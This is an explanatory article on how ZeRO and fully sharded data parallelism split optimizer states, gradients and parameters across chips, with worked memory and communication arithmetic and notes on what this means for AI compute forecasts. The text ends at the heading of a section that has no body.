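# Memory-efficient data-parallel training: how it raised the feasible size of language models, and what it means for AI forecasts

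## Why memory limits the size of a model in training

Memory-efficient data-parallel training is a family of methods for training neural networks that are too large for the memory of one chip. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and developers train it on hundreds or thousands of accelerator chips at once, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). The simplest way to share the work is to put a full copy of the model on every chip, but then one chip's memory limits the model's size. In 2019, researchers at Microsoft published ZeRO, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer, which divides the contents of memory among the chips instead of copying them to every chip. Training software still uses variants of it in 2026.

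Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its parameters take up 3 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. Yet neither TensorFlow nor PyTorch, two widely used software libraries, could train the model on a single chip with 32 GB of memory. The rest of the memory goes to things the chip needs only during training.

### What one training step keeps in memory

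Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model's layers, one after another. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the last layer predicts each next token. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions are. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes each parameter's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. In the update, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust all the parameters.

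The forward pass produces activations, the intermediate results of every layer. The chip cannot simply discard them, because the backward pass needs them to compute gradients. A layer is mostly a matrix multiplication, and the gradient of its weights is the error signal from later layers multiplied by the layer's input from the forward pass. The backward pass also adds one gradient per parameter to memory.

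The optimizer needs more memory than either the parameters or the gradients. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter. He, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, give them in this form, where g is the current gradient and β₁ and β₂ are constants that set how fast old values fade:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

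Adam then moves the parameter by an amount proportional to m/√v, so a parameter whose gradients keep the same sign moves further than one whose gradients fluctuate. Both averages carry over from step to step, so the chip has to store them for the whole run.

Mixed-precision training adds another copy of the parameters because it stores each one as both a 16-bit and a 32-bit number. Chips multiply 16-bit numbers several times faster than 32-bit ones, so the forward and backward passes use the 16-bit copy. But a single update is often much smaller than the parameter it changes. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that 16-bit addition can lose an update altogether when the parameter is at least 2,048 times larger. A Mandarin speech model trained with 16-bit parameters alone lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms. With a 32-bit master copy to collect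 the updates, the model matched ordinary 32-bit training.

Rajbhandari and colleagues add up the bill for mixed-precision training with Adam:

| Held for each parameter | Bytes | GB for 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter, 16-bit | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 3 |
| Master copy of the parameter, 32-bit | 4 | 6 |
| Average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 6 |
| Average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 6 |
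| Total | 16 | 24 |

The three 32-bit items are the optimizer states, which take 12 bytes per parameter. Parameters, gradients and optimizer states together make up the model states, which take eight times the memory of the 16-bit parameters alone.

The total depends on the number formats and optimizer a developer chooses. Olmo-core, the training software of the Allen Institute for AI, stores gradients in 32 bits, which brings the total to 18 bytes per parameter, according to Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. They also note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 combined 32-bit gradients with 16-bit versions of Adam's two averages. The same count gives 14 bytes for that combination. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained their models above 1 billion parameters with Adafactor,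 which keeps coarser statistics than Adam, citing "memory constraints".

Activations take additional memory, which grows with the batch as well as with the model. For GPT-2 with 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate 60 GB. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller count, in which each layer stores about sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes, where s is the sequence length, b the number of sequences, h the width of the layer and a its number of attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another). The second term grows with the square of the sequence length, so long texts need disproportionately more memory.

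*Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) developed activation checkpointing for deep networks. The method keeps only some of the activations and recomputes the others during the backward pass, so activation memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. It cuts GPT-2's 60 GB of activations to about 8 GB but adds roughly a third to the computation. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports the same overhead for storing only the input of each block of layers.

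Model states take 24 GB and activations take 8 GB, which fills the chip's 32 GB. Temporary buffers need room too. If the software gathers all of GPT-2's gradients into one 32-bit buffer before sending them to other chips, that buffer takes 6 GB. Free memory also gets split into scattered gaps, and in extreme cases Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs of very large models fail with over 30% of memory still free. A smaller batch would shrink the activations, but not the 24 GB of model states. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32 GB chip could hold the model states of 2 billion parameters if it held nothing else.

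### Why adding chips did not raise the limit

In ordinary data parallelism, every chip holds all the model states and processes a different part of the batch. After the backward pass, the chips average their gradients and each applies the same update to its own copy, so the copies stay identical. This speeds up training and needs few changes to the program. But adding chips doesn't make room for a larger model, because each chip must still hold a full copy. Sixty-four chips training GPT-2 this way would hold 1,536 GB of model states, of which only 24 GB are distinct.

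In data-parallel training, the whole model has to fit on one worker, which *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) calls the "one fundamental limitation" of the approach. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the practical limit at 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB chips, and adding chips does not raise it.

Chips with more memory raise the limit on model size but don't remove it. Tao and colleagues tested this on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. They kept every parameter on every chip and added experts. The model fitted in memory with 48 experts, about 19 billion parameters in total. With 64 it ran out of memory, although the arithmetic per token had hardly changed.

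The averaging of gradients relies on a group operation, the all-reduce. Every chip starts with its own list of numbers, and every chip ends with the sum of all the lists. Software commonly does this in two halves:

- In a reduce-scatter, the chips divide the list into as many pieces as there are chips, and each chip ends up with the finished sum for one piece.
- In an all-gather, each chip passes its piece to all the others, until every chip has the complete list.

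Each half of an all-reduce moves about one number per parameter to every chip, so the full operation moves about two. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that when N chips exchange partial sums, each chip must receive a minimum of 2(N − 1)/N numbers for each number in the list. Between the two halves, each chip holds the finished gradients for only its own piece of the model. It could update just that piece and store optimizer states only for it, a possibility that ZeRO uses.

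### Splitting the model itself

Engineers already had ways around the limit. Model parallelism gives each chip a part of the model, and it comes in two main forms.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. In the scheme of Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia, the chips divide the first of two successive weight matrices by columns and the second by rows. Each chip can then do its share of both multiplications, and the chips add up their results only at the end. With eight chips, each holds about an eighth of the model states and stores only part of the activations.

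Tensor parallelism requires frequent communication between chips. Every layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the next calculation has to wait for the result. Shoeybi and colleagues combined eight-way tensor parallelism with data parallelism to train a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 chips. Each chip ran at 76% of the speed it reached when training a model small enough to fit on one chip.

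That works as long as the chips that share a layer sit in one server, where the links are fast. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, they got less than 5% of the chips' peak speed. They were promoting a rival method, but Nvidia's own engineers reported a similar limit. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) write in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that tensor parallelism works well up to about 20 billion parameters on servers with eight 80 GB chips, but breaks down for larger models.

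Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different chips. Only the activations at the boundaries travel between them, which is far less traffic, so slower links between servers suffice. However, the last chip is idle until the first results reach it, and the first chip is idle until the backward pass returns to it. To reduce this idle time, the software splits the batch into microbatches and sends them through in turn. With p groups of layers and m microbatches, the idle time equals (p − 1)/m of the useful time. For eight groups, that is 88% with eight microbatches and 11% with 64.

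More microbatches usually mean a larger batch. The memory saving is also partial, because each chip holds just its share of the model states but must keep the activations of several microbatches at once. Korthikanti and colleagues conclude that pipeline parallelism cannot reduce activation memory while keeping the chips busy.

### Critical batch size and hardware utilization

The learning process also limits data parallelism. Each chip needs at least one sequence, so a batch of 512 sequences, the size Shoeybi and colleagues used for their 8.3-billion-parameter model, can occupy at most 512 data-parallel chips. Using more chips requires a larger batch, which helps little past a certain size. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all text, and once that estimate is precise enough, extra data hardly improves the training step.

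This happens at the critical batch size. In the standard approximation, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph adopt, a step with batch size b lowers the loss by ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b), where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch and b_noise measures how much gradients vary between examples. A batch of size b_noise gives half of the possible improvement, and a batch twice that size gives two thirds but requires twice the arithmetic.

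Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the critical batch size reached 1 to 2 million tokens by the end of training for their largest models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured it more directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They continued training from saved states of a model, trying several batch sizes from each, and looked for the largest batch that did not worsen the loss after 2 billion more tokens. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The older method, which infers the critical size from the noise in the gradients, gave estimates several orders of magnitude too low on the same models.

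The plateau was similar for models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) likewise found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data and hardly with the size of the model. Both teams worked with models far smaller than today's largest. If the pattern holds for larger models, increasing a model's size does not by itself allow the use of more data-parallel chips. This matters for ZeRO because its memory saving grows with the number of those chips.

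Hardware utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines the common version, model FLOPs utilization, as the model's operations per second divided by the combined peak of all the chips (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Recomputing activations usually does not count as useful work, so a run that saves memory by checkpointing scores lower. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 chips at 42.1% utilization with recomputation, and at 54.2% after finding ways to avoid most of it.

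Some recent figures are no higher than earlier ones. Tao and colleagues report 34% to 40% for mixture-of-experts models of 13 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining and 18% including restarts. Mixture-of-experts models tend to score lower because only arithmetic on the parameters in use counts as useful, while the chips must still store and update all the parameters.

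### Training compute and the question it raises

Training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues derive the factor of six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes four, because it needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass, one for the gradients of the weights and one for the error signal to the previous layer. Shoeybi and colleagues trained their 8.3-billion-parameter model on about 157 billion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²¹ operations. For mixture-of-experts models, the formula counts only the parameters used for each token.

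This rule does not include memory. The number of parameters determines whether a model fits on the chips, while the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens determines how long the chips must run. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that the model states of a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 chips with the full version of ZeRO, but expected that training it there could take more than a year. Still, memory and compute were closely tied in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any added compute on larger models, with ten times the compute going to a model about five times as large. A developer who followed that advice but could not fit the larger model had no good use for the extra chips.

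Forecasters track training compute because they can estimate it for many models and because it predicts performance fairly well. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, ten times more compute, used well, lowers the loss by about 11%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and attributes the growth to more chips in parallel, longer runs and better chips. It does not list methods for saving memory, though the use of more chips may depend on them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph credit practical training techniques, including ZeRO, with "enabling the rapid scaling of the past decade", but this does not settle whether removing the memory limit sped up the growth of AI training or only let growth from other causes, such as rising budgets and better chips, continue. If it sped growth up, part of the past trend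 came from a gain that developers can make only once, and a forecast that extends the trend needs a new gain to replace it. If it only let growth continue, the trend depends on money and chips until some other limit replaces memory.

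## How ZeRO divides the training memory, and the size limits this predicts

ZeRO keeps the arithmetic of data parallelism, with every chip running the whole model on its own part of the batch, and changes only how the model states are stored. Rajbhandari and colleagues observed that a chip does not need all of these states all the time. It uses the optimizer states only during the update, and a layer's parameters only while computing that layer. ZeRO therefore splits the states among the chips in three cumulative stages. Stage 1 splits the optimizer states, stage 2 also splits the gradients, and stage 3 also splits the parameters.

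In this example, four chips, A to D, train GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In ordinary data parallelism, each chip holds the full 24 GB of model states. ZeRO divides the list of parameters into quarters and assigns one to each chip.

### Stage 1: optimizer states

At stage 1, each chip still stores all the 16-bit parameters (3 GB) and all the gradients it computes (3 GB). It keeps optimizer states only for its own quarter of the parameters, so they take up 4.5 GB instead of 18 GB. The forward and backward passes run as before, because neither uses the optimizer states.

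After the backward pass, each of the four chips holds gradients from a different part of the batch. A reduce-scatter averages these gradients and leaves chip A with the averages for the first quarter of the parameters, chip B with those for the second, and so on. Each chip then updates its quarter of the 32-bit master copy and rounds the result to 16 bits. Its 16-bit copies of the other three quarters are now out of date, so an all-gather sends the updated quarters to every chip. All the chips then start the next step with the same complete set of parameters.

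This gives the same update as ordinary data parallelism because Adam updates each parameter separately, using that parameter's own gradient and two running averages. Chip A can therefore update its quarter without access to the rest. But the split can break other optimizers that need the norm of a whole group of parameters or the shape of a whole weight matrix, as Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023) warn in *PyTorch FSDP*, a paper on a later implementation of the same idea. Such optimizers need extra communication or a different way of dividing the model.

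Each of the four chips now holds 10.5 GB. For Ψ parameters on N chips, the general formula is 4Ψ + 12Ψ/N bytes.

### Stage 2: gradients

Chip A updates only the first quarter of the parameters, so it needs finished gradients only for that quarter. The backward pass produces gradients one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first. Suppose chip D updates the last layers. At stage 2, as soon as the gradients for those layers exist, the chips add them up on D, and A, B and C delete theirs. The same happens for C's layers, then B's, then A's.

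The software bundles the gradients for one chip's share before sending them, because a few large messages use the links better than many small ones. At the end of the backward pass, each chip holds 0.75 GB of gradients instead of 3 GB. The update and the final all-gather work as at stage 1. The total per chip falls to 8.25 GB, or 2Ψ + 14Ψ/N bytes in general.

### Stage 3: parameters

At stage 3, each chip permanently stores only its own quarter of the 16-bit parameters. When the forward pass reaches the layers in chip A's quarter, chip A broadcasts their parameters to the other three chips. All four chips run those layers on their own tokens, and then B, C and D delete the parameters they received. Chip B then broadcasts its quarter, and so on through the model.

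The backward pass goes through the quarters in reverse. Chip D broadcasts its layers again if the other chips have deleted them, and every chip computes gradients for those layers. The chips then add up the gradients on D, and every chip except D deletes the parameters and gradients. After the update, each chip broadcasts its updated parameters only when the next forward pass needs them, so there is no final all-gather.

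Each chip now holds a quarter of everything, 6 GB, and the general formula is 16Ψ/N. The worked example of Rajbhandari and colleagues is a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips:

| Method | Bytes per chip | GPT-2 on 4 chips (GB) | 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 16Ψ | 24 | 120 |
| Stage 1 | 4Ψ + 12Ψ/N | 10.5 | 31.4 |
| Stage 2 | 2Ψ + 14Ψ/N | 8.25 | 16.6 |
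| Stage 3 | 16Ψ/N | 6 | 1.9 |

With many chips, the terms divided by N become negligible, so stage 1 cuts memory by at most a factor of four and stage 2 by at most eight. On 1,024 chips, the model with 7.5 billion parameters still takes 30.1 GB per chip at stage 1 and 15.1 GB at stage 2, hardly less than on 64, but only 0.12 GB at stage 3. With 32 GB chips, a model can therefore have at most 8 billion parameters at stage 1 and 16 billion at stage 2, however many chips are used. Both limits are higher than that of ordinary data parallelism, but only the stage 3 limit grows with the number of chips.

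### What the division costs in communication

Ordinary data parallelism averages gradients with an all-reduce, which moves about 2Ψ numbers to each chip in every step, Ψ in a reduce-scatter and Ψ in an all-gather. Stages 1 and 2 keep both operations but update the parameters between them. After the reduce-scatter of gradients, each chip updates its share of the parameters, and the all-gather then distributes the new parameters instead of averaged gradients. The total is still about 2Ψ, so the first two stages save memory without adding traffic.

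Stage 3 needs an all-gather of parameters for the forward pass, a second one for the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter of gradients. The total communication is 3Ψ, or 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. For 7.5 billion parameters at 16 bits each, each chip communicates 45 GB per step instead of 30 GB.

These totals depend on the implementation. Microsoft's first version of stage 1 ran a full all-reduce on the gradients and then an all-gather on the parameters, so it also sent 3Ψ. The total for stage 3 assumes that a chip processes its part of the batch all at once. If the chip instead processes k smaller pieces to save memory, it gathers the parameters twice for each piece. It can add up the gradients locally and send them once at the end, for a total of (2k + 1)Ψ, but then it has to store a full set of gradients. Stage 1 sends 2Ψ regardless of k.

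Whether the traffic slows down training depends on how much arithmetic each chip does in the meantime. A chip that processes t tokens performs about 6Ψt operations and receives 3Ψ numbers at stage 3, which makes 2t operations per number. The model's size cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the number of tokens per chip. Once the batch reaches the critical batch size and a developer cannot usefully enlarge it, every added chip lowers t, and at some point the links can no longer keep up. *ZeRO++* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from Microsoft, names two situations in which ZeRO loses efficiency, small batches per chip and slow links between servers.

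ZeRO++ gives up some of the memory saving to reduce this traffic. It keeps a second 16-bit copy of the parameters in each server, divided among that server's chips, in addition to the normal division across all chips. The gather for the backward pass then stays inside the server, where links are fast. ZeRO++ also compresses the parameters to 8 bits for the forward gather and the gradients to 4 bits for the reduce-scatter. Traffic between servers, measured in 16-bit numbers, falls from 3Ψ to 0.75Ψ, with 0.5Ψ for the forward pass and 0.25Ψ for the gradients.

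With eight chips per server, the second copy takes an extra 2Ψ/8 bytes per chip. Xu, Shafi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning*, estimate that this reduces the maximum model size by about a fifth. On two servers of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with a total of 16 devices of 64 GB each, Stage 3 could hold about 68 billion parameters and ZeRO++ about 55 billion. The formulas give the same ratio, since 16Ψ/16 is one byte per parameter on each device and the second copy adds a quarter of a byte.

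Xu and colleagues then divided each kind of state to a different degree. They split the parameters between two neighbouring devices, the gradients among the eight devices of a server, and the optimizer states among all N devices. This takes 2Ψ/2 + 2Ψ/8 + 12Ψ/N bytes per device, not counting any further copies. In ZeRO's stages, each of the three divisors is either 1 or N.

### How stage 3 differs from tensor parallelism

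Stage 3 and tensor parallelism both leave each chip with a fraction of the parameters, but they divide the computation differently. In tensor parallelism, the chips in a group work on the same tokens, each with its own slice of a weight matrix, and exchange activations. At stage 3, each chip collects the whole matrix and applies it to its own tokens, as if it had stored the full model. The chips exchange parameters and gradients, but not activations.

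This affects speed because, in tensor parallelism, the next calculation has to wait for each exchange. Parameters do not depend on the calculation in progress, so a chip at stage 3 can fetch layer 5's parameters while it computes layer 4. Zhao and colleagues chose to communicate parameters for this reason.

Tensor parallelism's traffic also grows with the number of tokens in the batch, while stage 3's does not. A layer of width h in a GPT-style model has about 12h² parameters, so stage 3 moves 3 × 12h² = 36h² numbers to each chip per layer. Tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces per layer, each over h numbers per token. An all-reduce moves each number about twice, so T tokens require moving about 8hT numbers. The two amounts are equal at T = 4.5h, or about 37,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. A batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens has 14 times that many tokens, so tensor parallelism would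 move about 14 times as much data as stage 3. In practice its disadvantage is smaller, because developers spread such a batch over many tensor-parallel groups and keep each group inside one server.

Unlike stage 3, tensor parallelism never needs a complete layer on one chip, splits part of the activations, and lets several chips share a single sequence. Rajbhandari and colleagues therefore expected developers to keep using model parallelism when data parallelism alone would make the batch too large for efficient learning. ZeRO and tensor parallelism combine easily because ZeRO can divide the share of the model that each tensor-parallel chip holds.

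### Fully sharded data parallelism in PyTorch

Most developers know stage 3 either as DeepSpeed, the library in which Microsoft released ZeRO, or as fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), PyTorch's own version. PyTorch's developers added FSDP as a prototype in PyTorch 1.11, borrowing heavily from FairScale, a library from Meta. One of them describes it in a design note as an implementation of the algorithm commonly known as ZeRO-3. Zhao and colleagues wanted it inside PyTorch because outside tools relied on parts of PyTorch that kept changing. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) still calls the second version, FSDP2, the "workhorse paradigm" for training large models.

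FSDP divides the model into units, typically one per layer. The original version puts all of a unit's parameters in one list, pads the list so that it divides evenly, and gives each chip an equal slice. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a layer with 12 weights and 3 other parameters, divided among 16 chips. One padding number brings the list to 16, so each chip stores a single number. Because every chip stores a slice of every layer, all the chips send data at the same time. If one chip stored the whole layer, it would have to broadcast the layer to all the others.

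A training step then runs as follows:

- In the forward pass, the chips gather the full parameters of a unit, compute its output and delete the slices that belong to other chips. Meanwhile, the next unit's parameters are already on their way.
- In the backward pass, they gather the unit again, compute its gradients and delete the other chips' slices once more. A reduce-scatter leaves each chip with the summed gradients for its own slice.
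- In the update, each chip runs the optimizer on its slice, with no further communication of parameters.

At peak memory use, a chip holds its slice of all the parameters plus the largest unit in full, or Ψ/N + ψ parameters, where ψ is the size of the largest unit. If a developer wraps the whole model as a single unit, ψ equals Ψ, so every chip gathers the entire model at once and communication can no longer overlap with computation. Very small units save more memory but require more messages. When Zhao and colleagues sent a total of about a billion numbers in all-gathers of various sizes, the total time rose quickly once each all-gather carried fewer than 33 million.

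FSDP also differs from the original ZeRO in keeping no permanent 16-bit copy of the parameters. Each chip stores its slice only in 32 bits and rounds it to 16 bits when the chips gather a unit. If the gradients stay in 32 bits after the reduce-scatter, each parameter takes 4 bytes, its gradient 4 and Adam's averages 8. The total is still 16Ψ/N, though the breakdown is different. FSDP2 keeps this scheme but cuts each weight matrix along its first dimension instead of merging a unit's parameters into one list, which makes it easier to tell which parameters each chip holds.

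Developers can choose not to divide the parameters again after the forward pass. The current documentation, PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), calls this setting reshard_after_forward and describes three choices:

- With the setting on, the chips delete the gathered parameters after the forward pass and gather them again for the backward pass. This is stage 3, with 3Ψ of traffic.
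- With the setting off, they keep the gathered parameters until the backward pass has used them. Traffic falls to 2Ψ, but by the end of the forward pass every chip holds all the 16-bit parameters, so peak memory is close to that of stage 2.
- With a whole number such as 8, each chip keeps a larger slice, and a group of eight chips can reassemble the parameters for the backward pass. If the group is one server, this works like the second copy in ZeRO++.

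The setting is on by default for every unit except the outermost one, whose parameters the backward pass usually needs immediately. Even with the setting off, FSDP differs slightly from stage 2. *Pretraining Billion-scale Geospatial Foundational Models on Frontier* (2024) explains that the parameters stay divided outside the computation and are held whole only during the forward and backward passes. Turning the setting off is most useful with pipeline parallelism. A pipeline sends many microbatches through the same layers, and with the setting on, the chips would gather those layers again for each one.

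FSDP can also divide the model states within groups of chips, which Zhao and colleagues call hybrid sharding. Each group holds one complete set, and the groups average their gradients as in ordinary data parallelism. With groups of eight, each chip stores 16Ψ/8 = 2Ψ bytes, whatever the size of the cluster. If each group is one server, traffic between servers falls to about 0.25Ψ per chip, compared with 2Ψ for ordinary data parallelism and 3Ψ for full sharding. However, model size again has a fixed limit, which is 16 billion parameters for 32 GB chips in groups of eight. Hybrid sharding suits medium-sized models that are too big for one chip but would leave much of the memory empty if divided across the whole cluster.

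### Activations, buffers and fragmentation

Dividing the model states does not reduce the memory used by activations and temporary buffers or lost to fragmentation, so Rajbhandari and colleagues added separate measures for these.

ZeRO can also reduce activation memory when it runs together with tensor parallelism. All chips in a tensor-parallel group process the same tokens, so with activation checkpointing each stores an identical copy of every layer's input. ZeRO divides these inputs among the chips and gathers them again just before the backward pass uses them. One model in the ZeRO paper had 140 billion parameters in 175 layers of width 8,192. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the stored inputs would take about 47 GB on every chip, but dividing them among 16 chips reduces this to about 3 GB per chip. The software can also offload them to the host computer's main memory.

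ZeRO sends the gradients in several rounds through a temporary buffer of constant size, which is large enough to keep the links between devices busy. Merging all the gradients at once would require a buffer that grows with the model.

Memory becomes fragmented because some data, such as checkpointed activations, stay there for a long time while other data come and go around them. ZeRO reserves contiguous blocks for the long-lived data in advance and copies the data there as the chip produces them. Short-lived data then leave no unusable gaps between the long-lived data.

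ZeRO's partitioning does not reduce the memory that activations take up on each chip when training uses data parallelism alone. The only ways to reduce it are to checkpoint the activations, move them elsewhere or process fewer tokens at a time.

### The largest model that fits on paper

To find the largest model each method can hold, divide a chip's memory by the number of bytes per parameter. For a chip with C gigabytes, the limits in billions of parameters are:

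- C/16 for ordinary data parallelism
- C/(4 + 12/N) for stage 1
- C/(2 + 14/N) for stage 2
- CN/16 for stage 3

On 64 chips with 32 GB of memory each, the predicted limit is 2 billion parameters without ZeRO, 7.6 billion with stage 1, 14.4 billion with stage 2 and 128 billion with stage 3. Stage 1 needs no extra communication and no change to the model. Stage 3 gives the largest increase because it multiplies the limit without ZeRO by the number of chips.

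Tensor parallelism multiplies each of these limits again. If M chips share each layer, every chip starts with Ψ/M parameters, and ZeRO divides the states of that smaller share. Rajbhandari and colleagues worked with Nvidia servers of 16 chips each. They assumed 16-way tensor parallelism inside each server and 64-way data parallelism across 64 servers, for 1,024 chips in total. Every limit rises by a factor of 16:

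| Method | 64 chips of 32 GB | 1,024 chips of 32 GB, with 16-way tensor parallelism | 64 chips of 192 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2 | 32 | 12 |
| Stage 1 | 7.6 | 122 | 46 |
| Stage 2 | 14.4 | 230 | 87 |
| Stage 3 | 128 | 2,048 | 768 |

*Limits in billions of parameters, if model states fill the whole memory.*

The middle column gives the baseline for judging ZeRO's gains. In 2019, engineers could already, in theory, fit a model with 32 billion parameters by combining tensor parallelism with ordinary data parallelism. Stage 1 raises that limit by a factor of 3.8 and stage 2 by a factor of 7.2. Stage 3 raises it by a factor of 64, but the baseline stores 64 identical copies of the model. Engineers could also have removed those copies by splitting the model further, though training would have been slower.

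The paper's best-known claim, that ZeRO could fit a trillion parameters on 1,024 chips, comes from the formula for stage 3. A trillion parameters at 16 bytes each take 16,000 GB. Spread over 1,024 chips, that is 15.6 GB per chip, about half of each chip's 32 GB. By the same formula, 500 chips would be enough if nothing else used memory.

Those 1,024 chips can be arranged in two ways, both of which take 15.6 GB per chip. ZeRO alone would use all of them for data parallelism, so each batch would need at least 1,024 sequences. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, that is about a million tokens, near the lower end of the range that Kaplan and colleagues estimated for the critical batch size of their largest models. Combining ZeRO with 16-way tensor parallelism would reduce the minimum to 64 sequences.

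The claim covered only memory and was based on arithmetic. Rajbhandari and colleagues had implemented only stage 1 when they first made it. They estimated that the training could take more than a year by comparing it with that of BERT-Large, a language model with 330 million parameters, which 1,024 similar chips could train in 67 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 3,000 times as much computation per example, so at that rate it would take 140 days to train on the same data. They also expected a larger model to need more data and longer sequences. They thought that training such a model in a reasonable time would require a machine capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second.

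Newer chips with more memory raise all the limits by the same factor. AMD's MI300X, which *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) used to test FSDP, has 192 GB, six times as much as the chips in the original calculation. With 64 of them, the limits become 12, 46, 87 and 768 billion parameters. At stage 3, 84 of these chips could hold the model states of a trillion-parameter model, and 1,024 could hold those of a 12-trillion-parameter model.

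Chips with more memory can train larger models with ordinary data parallelism, but the size limit is still low. Xu and colleagues note that a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB for its model states. That fits on an MI300X but not on an 80 GB chip. Stage 3 is also of limited help to developers with few chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters on eight chips, where even full division leaves 140 GB of model states on each. A developer with 80 GB chips would need at least 14.

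### What the limits leave out

All these limits assume that model states fill the entire memory. At stage 3, 128 billion parameters on 64 chips take 16 × 128/64 = 32 GB per chip, which leaves nothing for activations, buffers or gathered layers. Training that model on that cluster would require further measures such as offloading. At stage 1, a model with 7.5 billion parameters leaves 0.6 GB free per chip.

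The original paper nevertheless states in places that ZeRO "can train" models of these sizes, and later work has repeated the claim. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero Redundancy Distributed Learning with Differential Privacy*, write that the three stages "at most train" models of 7.6, 14.4 and 128 billion parameters on 64 chips. These numbers are correct as upper bounds. Xu and colleagues are more explicit, saying that their figure of 68 billion on Frontier excludes data batches, temporary buffers and activations.

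As a simple correction, setting aside a quarter of each 32 GB chip for other uses lowers the limits on 64 chips by a quarter, to 1.5 billion parameters for ordinary data parallelism and 5.7, 10.8 and 96 billion for ZeRO's stages 1, 2 and 3. The practical limit of 1.4 billion parameters for ordinary data parallelism corresponds to 22.4 GB of model states, so about 30% of the memory went to other uses. In Microsoft's first tests of stage 1, the largest model that ran on 64 chips had 6.2 billion parameters, about four fifths of the theoretical limit.

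Stage 3 needs some temporary memory that the other stages don't, because each chip must briefly hold complete layers. One of the models in the ZeRO paper had 80 billion parameters in 100 layers, so each layer has about 0.8 billion parameters and takes 1.6 GB at 16 bits. The backward pass also needs room for that layer's gradients, which FSDP2 then copies into a 32-bit buffer twice their size. Wang and colleagues estimate that the temporary data for one layer can reach four times the size of its 16-bit parameters. For a layer of this size, that is 6.4 GB, or a fifth of the memory on a 32 GB chip.

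Adding chips does not shrink this overhead. Rajbhandari and colleagues wrote that ZeRO could fit models of "arbitrary size" given enough chips, which holds for models that grow by adding layers. Wider layers, however, take more memory on every chip. If a layer needs four times the memory of its 16-bit parameters, a layer of width h takes about 96h² bytes, which would fill 32 GB at a width of about 18,000. Beyond that, developers have to split each layer across chips with tensor parallelism or use units smaller than a layer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged the constraint but considered full layers manageable for the vast majority of applications.

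Fragmentation can use up the remaining memory. Zhao and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on 128 chips of 80 GB each, for which the formula gives about 22 GB of model states per chip. With two sequences per chip, PyTorch's memory manager still used all 80 GB, even with activation checkpointing. The model ran, but the backward pass took 86% of each step instead of the usual 67%, because the software repeatedly had to free and reassign memory.

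On chips with large memories, activations can take up far more memory than the model states. Kurzynski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight MI300X chips, for which the stage 3 formula gives 16 GB of model states per chip. They tried every combination of batch size and sequence length that fitted into each chip's 192 GB. The largest combinations per chip were four sequences of 4,096 tokens and two of 8,192.

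## The largest models run in the developers' own tests

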